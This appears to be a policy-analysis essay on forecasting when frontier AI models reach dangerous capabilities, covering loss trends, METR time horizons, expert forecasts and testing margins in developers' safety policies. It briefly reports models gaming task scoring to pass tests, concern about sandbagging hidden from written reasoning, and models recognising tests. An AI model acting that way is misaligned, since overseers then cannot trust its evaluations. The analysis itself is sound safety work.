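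Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed value. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this was not hard. They are right about the arithmetic, since one can divide the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens. Pachocki's first caveat is broader, though, because developers also use different test data and training mixtures. A model trained on more code would probably do better on code without being more capable in general.

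Microsoft may already have tried a direct comparison. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*, a Japanese news page, reports that Microsoft's base model MAI-2 scored 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation data, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But Hindustan Times wrote that no figures from other developers were available. Even if the Microsoft figure is correct, the two models may not be equally capable, and PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's head of AI said developers' scores are not directly comparable.

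OpenAI's own series may have a similar flaw. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, which usually means that text is split into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. Without a correction, the figures would understate progress after GPT-4 and make the later improvement look more sudden than it was.

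The choice of test data also makes earlier models hard to compare with later ones. Pachocki wrote that code is a poor proxy for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI had trained them on, and that general text would be better for comparing them with modern models. The published series starts with GPT-3.5, so a forecaster cannot use it to check whether earlier jumps in ability followed the same pattern.

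### The sudden fall in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's published models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Going from a model with a loss of 0.76 to a successor with a loss between 0.68 and 0.7 would take five or six months at the newer rate and about three years at the older one.

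Which rate to use depends on what caused the bend. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI and existential risk, worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI has only a small amount of held-out data. Such an artefact could arise if newer training data included more code resembling the test code, because loss on the test code would then fall faster than loss on text in general. Publishing the same models' losses on several other kinds of text would settle much of this question.

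Even if the bend is real, it may be temporary. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that public information explains most of it. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used the computing power that had built up in the meantime. The post treats this as the default explanation.

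OpenAI's account is similar. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and partly to automation. He adds that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. If the company was mainly catching up, loss should fall more slowly once it has used up the backlog. If automation becomes the main cause, the fast rate could continue or increase. A forecaster cannot tell from the curve alone which will happen, and the steeper line covers less than a year.

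Extrapolation is harder still because the lowest achievable loss is unknown. Pachocki expects loss to stay above zero, but he does not know how much of the test data is inherently unpredictable. The constant c in the scaling law represents this amount. As models approach this floor, loss will fall more slowly, but he expects each small improvement to bring a larger gain in intelligence.

Suppose b is again −0.05 and a developer wants to reduce the loss from 0.76 to 0.69. If the floor is 0.5, the reducible part of the loss has to fall from 0.26 to 0.19, which takes about 500 times as much effective compute. If the floor is 0.6, it has to fall from 0.16 to 0.09, which takes about 100,000 times as much. The real exponent may be quite different, but a small error in the floor can still change the forecast greatly. OpenAI can estimate the floor from its small training runs, while outsiders who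 have only the published points mostly have to guess.

### Progress that loss does not record

The most serious objection is that a model can become more capable after pretraining without its base model getting any better at predicting text. Writing out a chain of reasoning before answering lets a model solve much harder problems. Pachocki lists this among his caveats and calls the increase in capability drastic.

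OpenAI's data shows that a forecaster relying on loss could miss much of a developer's progress. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar scores. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning models and other later training. Yet in 2025, several developers could no longer rule out that their models would help novices with biological weapons.

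A forecaster who watched only loss would have seen an almost flat line and might have concluded that dangerous abilities were far off. Pachocki's account of latent ability offers a partial explanation. He says that GPT-4's productive use of step-by-step reasoning led OpenAI to develop reasoning models, so the potential already existed in 2023, but OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model, o1, until September 2024. If an ability can remain latent for a year and a half until someone learns how to elicit it, the loss at which it becomes possible does not reliably indicate when it becomes dangerous.

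A developer has good reason to expect new abilities when loss is falling quickly, but learns very little from a flat loss curve about whether the danger is growing. The developer also needs to track improvements in later training separately.

Loss may also become less informative once developers have a reason to manipulate it. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thought a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberately worsening perplexity on a particular dataset would be easy, but thought perplexity was still harder to manipulate than most alternatives. OpenAI has every reason to measure loss honestly as long as it uses the figure only to guide its own research.

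### What to prepare for an unnamed ability

In the Beta's hypothetical cybersecurity case, a forecast from loss could have given the six months' warning if the scaling law held and nothing important changed in later training. It could not have shown that the risk was in cybersecurity, because that requires results on cybersecurity tasks, either from weaker models that already succeed some of the time or from fine-tuned ones.

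Predicting when a model's loss will fall is useful for some safeguards, even if nobody can predict which capabilities will come with the fall. A developer can start work on securing the model's weights as soon as it expects a large fall in loss, because that security helps against many threats. It can also reserve staff and computing time to test the new model on a much wider range of tasks than usual before anyone uses it. Safeguards against a specific danger, such as filters for questions about viruses, have to wait until somebody knows what the danger is.

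Pachocki's warning about oversight implies that the developer has to use the models it has now to develop better methods of finding unknown abilities. If models in the range from 0.68 to 0.7 are better at recognizing tests, its usual methods will become less reliable just when it needs them.

Developers could also make these forecasts easier to judge by registering predictions for a range of abilities before training a large model, as OpenAI planned in 2023. Over several generations of models, this would show which abilities can be predicted from loss. Pachocki's range is already such a prediction, but a loose one, because almost any impressive new ability would seem to confirm it. A list of specific tasks with an expected score for each would be possible to disprove.

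## Forecasting from trend lines and expert judgement

Forecasters can also predict capabilities without using training compute or prediction loss. They can plot how successive models performed on a set of tasks and extend the line, or ask specialists and experienced forecasters when a model will reach a given level of capability. The best-known trend line tracks METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

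### How METR builds a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 software and research tasks that a computer can score. The shortest, such as picking which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take many hours. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times as fast.

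METR paid skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and recorded more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no time from a successful attempt.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

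P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here t is how long the task takes people, and METR fits h and β to the model's results. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability of success is 50 percent, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. The value of β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about 4.9 hours at 50 percent success and 49 minutes at 80 percent. A logistic curve through these two points has a slope (β) of about 0.77, using the natural logarithm of task length. On that curve, the model would have about a 23 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person 24 hours.

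The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, which corresponds to a constant doubling time. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days.

They trust the slope of this line more than any single point on it, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later reanalysis, supports them. It allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them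 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error in the level still shifts the forecast date. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the 207-day doubling time.

### How the choice of window moves the date

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a second version of the measure with 228 tasks. Of these, 31 were eight hours or longer, up from 14 in the first version. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at about 196 days, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

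Kwa and colleagues used their trend to forecast when a model would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, but they gave a 50% chance of reaching it in 2027 or earlier if progress followed the faster trend of 2024 and 2025. In the newer January table, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, almost exactly five doublings short of 167 hours.

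| Doubling time | Models behind it | Time to reach 167 hours | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 34 months | September 2028 |
| 131 days | Since 2023, new tasks | 21 months | September 2027 |
| 89 days | Since 2024, new tasks | 15 months | February 2027 |

A developer that needed 12 months to prepare would have had 22 months to spare on the first line and three on the last.

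Fitting a trend only to recent models is appealing if developers' methods have changed, as they did when reasoning models arrived in 2024. But a recent window contains fewer models, so one or two exceptional releases can skew the trend. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it was based on only seven frontier models.

The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

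Another problem is that some doublings may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

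Leading models crossed much of that easy stretch in 2024, so the 89-day figure may partly reflect where its window starts. A rough check using only models already past that stretch gives a doubling time of about 113 days, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes nine months later. That is slower than 89 days, but still nearly twice as fast as the original trend.

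The estimated doubling time also depends on the success rate used to define the time horizon. In Metavert's figures, the 50 percent horizon rose from 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later. The 80 percent horizon rose only from 49 minutes to 70. Taken literally, these figures give a doubling time of eight weeks at 50 percent and 20 weeks at 80 percent. Two models cannot establish a trend, and both sets of estimates are very uncertain, but anyone quoting a doubling time from recent releases should also give the success rate.

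### The ceiling of the task suite

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if its task suite includes tasks that the model usually fails. By early 2026 the suite had few such tasks left. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's David Rein warned readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

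The long tasks are also the least well calibrated. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Timing several skilled people on a task that takes each of them a week is slow and expensive, so human times get harder to measure just as evaluators need longer tasks to test models.

Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the work, and this cheating added a larger uncertainty. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted such runs. The lowest and highest figures are at least four and a half doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress even at the 89-day rate. The lowest would put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is well past a working month, which the original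 trend had placed in 2029.

None of the three figures is simply correct. Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure understates its ability if it could have completed the task honestly, while counting the run as a success overstates its ability if it could not. A forecaster might reasonably use the low figure as a lower bound, but fitting a trend line to a lower bound for one model and ordinary estimates for the others would be a mistake.

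Gaps in the record are also a problem for trend forecasts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with the chart, warns that METR may measure some models only after a delay and skip others. When Metavert read the data file on 6 October 2026, the last logged update was from 8 May. Between those dates, OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

On 20 November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.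 But models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What a long horizon means outside the suite

These results bear on an old complaint that the chart's tasks are unlike most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart gives almost no information about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or cause disaster. He objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. He takes much of the first objection from METR's own researchers, who note that their tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, rarely limit resources and rarely penalize mistakes.

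Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection. They rated their longer tasks on 16 factors that make work "messier", such as a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. However, models improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks. If that continues, messiness lowers the trend line but doesn't flatten it, and a forecaster can correct for it by predicting a later date.

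Familiarity with the work also greatly affects how long a task takes. When METR gave outside contractors real problems from its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models performed as the contractors' times would predict. A five-hour horizon may therefore correspond to well under an hour of work for an experienced insider.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* found an even larger gap between benchmark trends and the figures AI companies have released about their own work. Models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates derived from benchmark trends were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The 16-minute figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Naam also argues that the gap at OpenAI widened between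 June and October, so shifting the trend line down by a fixed amount would not be enough.

These company figures are a better guide than METR's suite to how soon AI will automate research inside a developer, but the suite may be a better guide to some dangers, such as cyberattacks. Someone attacking another organisation's software usually lacks an insider's knowledge, as METR's contractors did, and can clearly tell when an attempt works. Guiding a novice through laboratory work has neither feature, so a long time horizon on software tasks is much weaker evidence about biological weapons.

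The objection that a 50 percent success rate is too low also has less force for misuse. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to a 50 percent time horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. He called 50 percent a low bar and noted that the chart cannot show whether models are reliable. His objection is sound for someone who plans to replace an engineer with a model, but an attacker who can easily retry may need only a 10 percent success rate. On the curve for Claude Opus 4.5, the 10 percent horizon would be about 84 hours. This is only an extrapolation, since METR has hardly any tasks that long, but it shows that a 50 percent horizon can understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

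### A trend line for cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has applied the same idea to a dangerous capability by estimating how quickly the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete has grown, again measured by the time a human expert would need. It first estimated that this length doubled about every eight months, then later revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI reported that the newest models were above both trend lines.

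The revision would have left anyone planning safeguards with less time. By the lead-time formula, a model at one-eighth of a threshold would be 24 months away from it at the first rate and 14 months away at the second. If safeguards take 12 months to prepare, the margin shrinks from 12 months to two. Models performing above the second trend line could have eliminated that margin too.

A model can score above the trend line because progress has permanently sped up, because one developer has made a single large advance, or because the tests have become too easy to measure it properly. Forecasters can tell these explanations apart only after several more models have been released, and by then much of the warning time has passed.

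AISI's measure is closer than METR's to a developer's cyber thresholds because it covers cyber tasks, but there is still no agreed value at which a model becomes High or Critical. Experts might take days or months to do what OpenAI's Critical definition describes, depending on the systems they attack, so a forecaster has to choose a number of hours to turn a cyber trend into a date for Critical. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, choosing 400 hours instead of 100 makes the forecast date more than nine months later.

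### Predicting scores on particular tests

Forecasts of particular test results are easier to check, because the forecaster names the test and the score beforehand. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind built tests of persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread and sustain copies of itself) and self-reasoning. They found no strong dangerous abilities in the Gemini 1.0 models. They then commissioned eight professional forecasters to estimate when a model would first score highly on the tests. The median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the capability.

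A developer could plan its safeguards from dates like these, but it is too early to judge the forecasts as a set, because three of the five years in the range are still to come. One general forecast of AI progress is not enough, because the first and last capabilities were expected four years apart, which is ample time to finish one safeguard before starting another.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) used a statistical method instead of a panel. They measured a model's general ability with ratings based on people's votes between pairs of chatbots. They predicted this ability from the model's release date, then used an S-shaped curve to predict the model's benchmark score from its ability. Before forecasting, they compared six such methods on the results of 38 existing models.

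One of the benchmarks Pimpale and colleagues used was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software with automatic checks. They predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would fix 87 percent of the bugs, and models with simple, general-purpose tools would fix 54 percent. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, so the first forecast was slightly too high. The second was much too low, since the best models reached about 74 percent with minimal tools. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored gains from letting models reason for longer.

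Both errors suggest that models came to need less help from specialized software around them, so the difference between careful and basic elicitation shrank. The low forecast is the more worrying mistake for safety because a developer that relied on it would have underestimated what someone with little skill could get out of a model.

Another forecast failed within months. Researchers had studied the length of task that models can complete without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they made a median forecast that this time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes for Astra, and even the bottom of its wider range is 8 minutes. Astra scored close to the maximum on the tests, so the exact value is doubtful, but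 the forecast was clearly too low.

This matters for safeguards because developers often look for sandbagging and deception in a model's written reasoning. A model that can do half an hour's work without writing anything down gives them less reasoning to examine. A team that had relied on the original forecast would have expected to have several more years to find another method.

### Asking experts

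Researchers cannot draw trend lines for dangers that have never happened, so they ask people for forecasts instead. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, has run the most relevant studies. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), FRI surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments.

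The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked experts to estimate the yearly chance of an epidemic that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and that kills more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent when FRI asked them to assume that certain AI capabilities existed, including a model that could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. With safeguards such as compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger protections on AI models, it fell to 0.4 percent.

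Unlike a trend line, this design connects a measurable result to an estimate of harm, and then to the benefit of particular safeguards. It therefore gives a developer a reason to prepare for a specific test score.

The weak part of the forecast was the date, which most of the experts got wrong by more than five years. They expected no model to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, before FRI had published the study. The experts were specialists in the subject of the test, but they may have known little about how fast language models were improving.

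The yearly risk did not necessarily jump to 1.5 percent in April 2025, because the experts may have pictured a model that was useful in the laboratory as well as good at answering questions. In the trial by Hong and colleagues that summer, novices with AI were no better at completing the core tasks than novices without it. The experts expected the test result much later than it came, and the trial does not settle whether they also overestimated the risk that would follow.

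FRI's later panel did better on a measure with a published trend. In 2026, its median expert expected the best 80 percent time horizon to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR's measurement for the leading model was already 3 hours and 6 minutes. Another 10 percent growth in the remaining eight months would reach the median forecast, so the forecast was probably too low, though by much less than the virology forecast. Panel members forecasting a time horizon can draw on recent data and have less need to imagine something new.

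Experts also underestimated how much AI would speed up its own development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In November, METR reported on a study conducted inside Anthropic from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

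That estimate is very uncertain. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and its low end matches the high end of Greenblatt's. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR also warned that the index behind the estimate covers easily checked tasks and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs, but METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain much of it.

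People inside a company are not necessarily better judges. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because employees gave them little thought and partly because faster individual work does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

The report led many forecasters to bring their dates forward at the same time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists among them the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, and the researcher Paul Christiano. He thinks the new dates are closer to the truth, but that people should have reached them months earlier from what OpenAI and Anthropic had already said. He also worries that some have gone too far. When many forecasters react to the same document, their agreement is weaker evidence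 than agreement among as many independent forecasters would be.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The table compares these forecasts with what happened. The first row extends the 207-day trend from o3's horizon of 121 minutes on METR's newer tasks to the release of Claude Opus 4.6 about ten months later. The last row comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Naam reports that its fast scenario had models completing software tasks several months long by now.

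| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 50% time horizon | 5.4 hours in February 2026 | 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 60.6 | Probably too slow |
| AISI, cyber tasks | Doubling every 8 months | Revised to 4.7 months, then models above both lines | Too slow |
| Pimpale and colleagues, best agents | 87% at the start of 2026 | About 81% | Slightly too fast |
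| Pimpale and colleagues, simple agents | 54% at the start of 2026 | About 74% | Too slow |
| Horizon without written reasoning | 7 minutes by 2028 | Roughly 15 to 40 minutes in 2026 | Too slow |
| FRI, virology test | After 2030 | April 2025 | Too slow by over five years |
| FRI, 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May | Probably too slow |
| Greenblatt, speed-up from AI | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3 | Probably too slow |
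| *AI 2027*, software tasks | Several months long by late 2026 | 16 minutes at 80% success on OpenAI's own work | Too fast for real work |

The *AI 2027* comparison is between different kinds of work. *AI 2027* made its forecast for tasks like METR's and expected a gap between performance on those tasks and on ordinary work. METR's suite had too few long tasks to show whether a model could complete one lasting months, so the forecast remains hard to judge on its original scale. Read as a forecast of what AI could do inside a company, it was far too high.

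Most of the other wrong forecasts were too slow, and the largest error by a wide margin came from experts predicting a test in a field other than AI. However, several of the nine rows reflect the same acceleration after 2024, so they are not independent evidence. People also tend to remember and write about forecasts that failed. If progress slowed in 2027, forecasters who had just adopted the steepest recent trend would all predict progress that was too fast.

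Forecasters have tended to underestimate scores on tests with clear answers, and the boldest of them overestimated how quickly those scores would turn into useful work. A threshold such as High in biology lies somewhere between test performance and the work those forecasters predicted, since it requires practical help for real people but not the replacement of a whole profession. Forecasters therefore can't assume that either error applies to it.

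When planning safeguards, underestimating the pace of progress is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it can leave a developer with a dangerous model and no safeguards ready. Given the forecasting record, a developer should use the shortest credible doubling time, 89 days in METR's January figures, to decide when to start on the safeguards that take longest to build, even if it thinks a slower rate is more likely. It can then use later measurements to decide whether to slow that work.

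Forecasts of this quality are good enough for deciding what to begin and in what order, but not to justify waiting. A developer that had treated the virology experts' date as a deadline would have aimed to have its biological safeguards ready in about 2030. Developers introduced those safeguards in 2025 because they had tested their models and could no longer rule out the danger.

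## Warning margins: acting before a threshold is confirmed

A developer that cannot predict when a dangerous capability will arrive can still track how close its models are to it. It sets an alarm below the capability threshold and acts when a model triggers it. The distance between the alarm and the threshold is the warning margin, which developers also call a safety buffer. The developer has to test often enough that no model can go from below the alarm to above the threshold between two tests. It also needs a rule for unclear results, which is usually to treat a threshold as crossed when tests cannot rule it out.

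### The testing rules as first written

Anthropic (2023) explained in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy why a company that means to stop just short of a threshold can overshoot it. Models come in discrete sizes, and serious tests are slow, partly because they often require fine-tuning.

Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model reached the capability threshold, aiming for a margin of 6x in effective compute. A model just below the warning level at one test would then still be below the threshold after another fourfold increase, so training could continue while staff ran the next test.

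If the warning was triggered and the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and study the model. If the model was close to the next level, Anthropic would not resume training until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

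In the Beta, three months later, OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled or a "major algorithmic breakthrough" occurred. A hundredfold increase, roughly the step between the main GPT releases up to GPT-4, would have required about six tests under OpenAI's rule and three under Anthropic's. OpenAI relied on forecasts rather than a margin in effective compute, since some of its duties began once it expected a model to reach "high" or "critical".

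Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, called for "early warning evaluations" after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Later versions add an "alert threshold" to these tests, which signals that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round. The right threshold therefore depends on how often the company tests its models and how fast they improve.

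| Policy | Growth in effective compute between tests | Other trigger | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | Every 3 months | 6x |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Just over 2x | Major algorithmic breakthrough | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | No figure |

### How a model can pass the alarm unseen

Suppose a developer tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and sets its alarm at one-sixth of the threshold. The latest model is just below the alarm. After another fourfold increase, the next model is at about two-thirds of the threshold, so it sets off the alarm while still a factor of 1.5 below the threshold.

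Now suppose that better post-training (improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, prompting and tools) adds the equivalent of another 5x between the two tests, and that the developer's measure of compute misses it. The two gains multiply to 20x, which puts the next model at more than three times the threshold. The alarm goes off at the next test, but by then the developer already has a dangerous model. To avoid this, it needs

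margin > growth in compute between tests × other gains between tests

A gain equivalent to 5x the training compute is realistic for some tasks. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) reviewed published techniques and estimated how much training compute would have produced the same improvement. The estimate was more than 5x for most techniques and more than 20x for some. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The gains varied by task, so nobody can simply multiply them together or assume they apply to a dangerous capability.

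More recently, OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which suggests that post-training can account for most of a developer's progress for years at a time. This evidence does not give a multiplier.

Anthropic had anticipated part of this problem. It counted a model as dangerous if the model could gain the ability through further post-training for less than 1 percent of its total training cost. However, this rule covered only the best techniques known at the time, and the overshoot in the example comes from a technique discovered after the test.

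Anthropic's definition of effective compute was also meant to include better fine-tuning, so a fivefold gain from fine-tuning alone should have triggered a test. But its example of how to track effective compute was loss on a test set, which post-training may barely affect. A developer that tracked effective compute this way, using OpenAI's loss figures, could have gone from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 without reaching the next compute trigger.

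The three-month rule was therefore essential. The table is based on the assumptions that post-training adds 5x a year at a steady pace, that compute grows by the full interval between tests, and that the model starts just below an alarm set at one-sixth of the threshold.

| Testing rule | Largest growth between tests | Next model, as a multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Every 4x, with a year between tests | 20x | 3.3 |
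| Every 2x, with a year between tests | 10x | 1.7 |
| Every 4x, and at least every 6 months | 8.9x | 1.5 |
| Every 4x, and at least every 3 months | 6.0x | Just under 1 |

Halving the compute interval is not enough if tests are still a year apart. With a test every three months, Anthropic's margin barely holds and leaves no time to run the test. The margin could still fail if a single new technique delivered the whole 5x in a week. OpenAI's extra trigger, a major breakthrough, handles such sudden gains better if staff recognize the breakthrough when it happens.

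To set a warning margin, such as an alarm 6x below a threshold, a developer also has to forecast how a model at that distance would score. If an ability appears late and suddenly, a model might fail every attempt at both one-sixth and one-half of the threshold, so its score on that task couldn't distinguish the two. The developer then has to base the alarm on easier tasks that models master earlier.

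Tests that use easier tasks produce more false alarms. Anthropic expected some, and its policy allowed it to replace a test that triggered too early, once it had confirmed that the model was not close to the next level. But the people deciding whether the test was too sensitive would be working for a company whose training was on hold, which could bias them toward saying it was.

### How much time a margin gives

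One can convert a margin into months by assuming a growth rate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows 9x. If two years of progress at that rate happened in one year, effective compute would grow 81x.

| | At 9x a year | At 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time between tests at every 4x | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
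| Time to grow through a 6x margin | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Time left if the alarm goes off at the last possible test | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

The last row assumes that the model was just below the alarm at the previous test and that only compute triggers a new test. A developer that needs 12 months to build its safeguards would finish far too late at either rate. To have a full year after the latest possible alarm, it would need a margin of 36x (4 × 9) at the slower rate and 324x (4 × 81) at the faster one. An alarm that far below the threshold would go off for models with very little dangerous ability.

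Anthropic's margin in 2023 could be as small as 6x because the company had promised to pause training when a test triggered the warning. The margin only had to cover the time between tests and the time needed to run them, since the pause would provide the remaining time to prepare safeguards. A developer that intends to keep training while it builds safeguards needs a margin that covers the entire preparation time, which means relying on a forecast again.

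### What the current policies keep

Anthropic has moved from compute intervals to regular reports. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. For some powerful models that it uses only internally, it has 30 days to publish this analysis after determining that they may pose significantly greater risks.

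The timing rules for these reports don't mention effective compute or a safety buffer. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It has also dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. A report every six months can inform the public about risk, but it cannot replace testing during training, when a company can still stop before it has a dangerous model.

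Under version 2, OpenAI tests models mainly release by release. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI adds that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it updates a model or has reason to think its risks have changed. These tests can catch a gain from post-training if somebody notices it, but the doubling rule in the Beta required a test even if nobody had noticed a gain.

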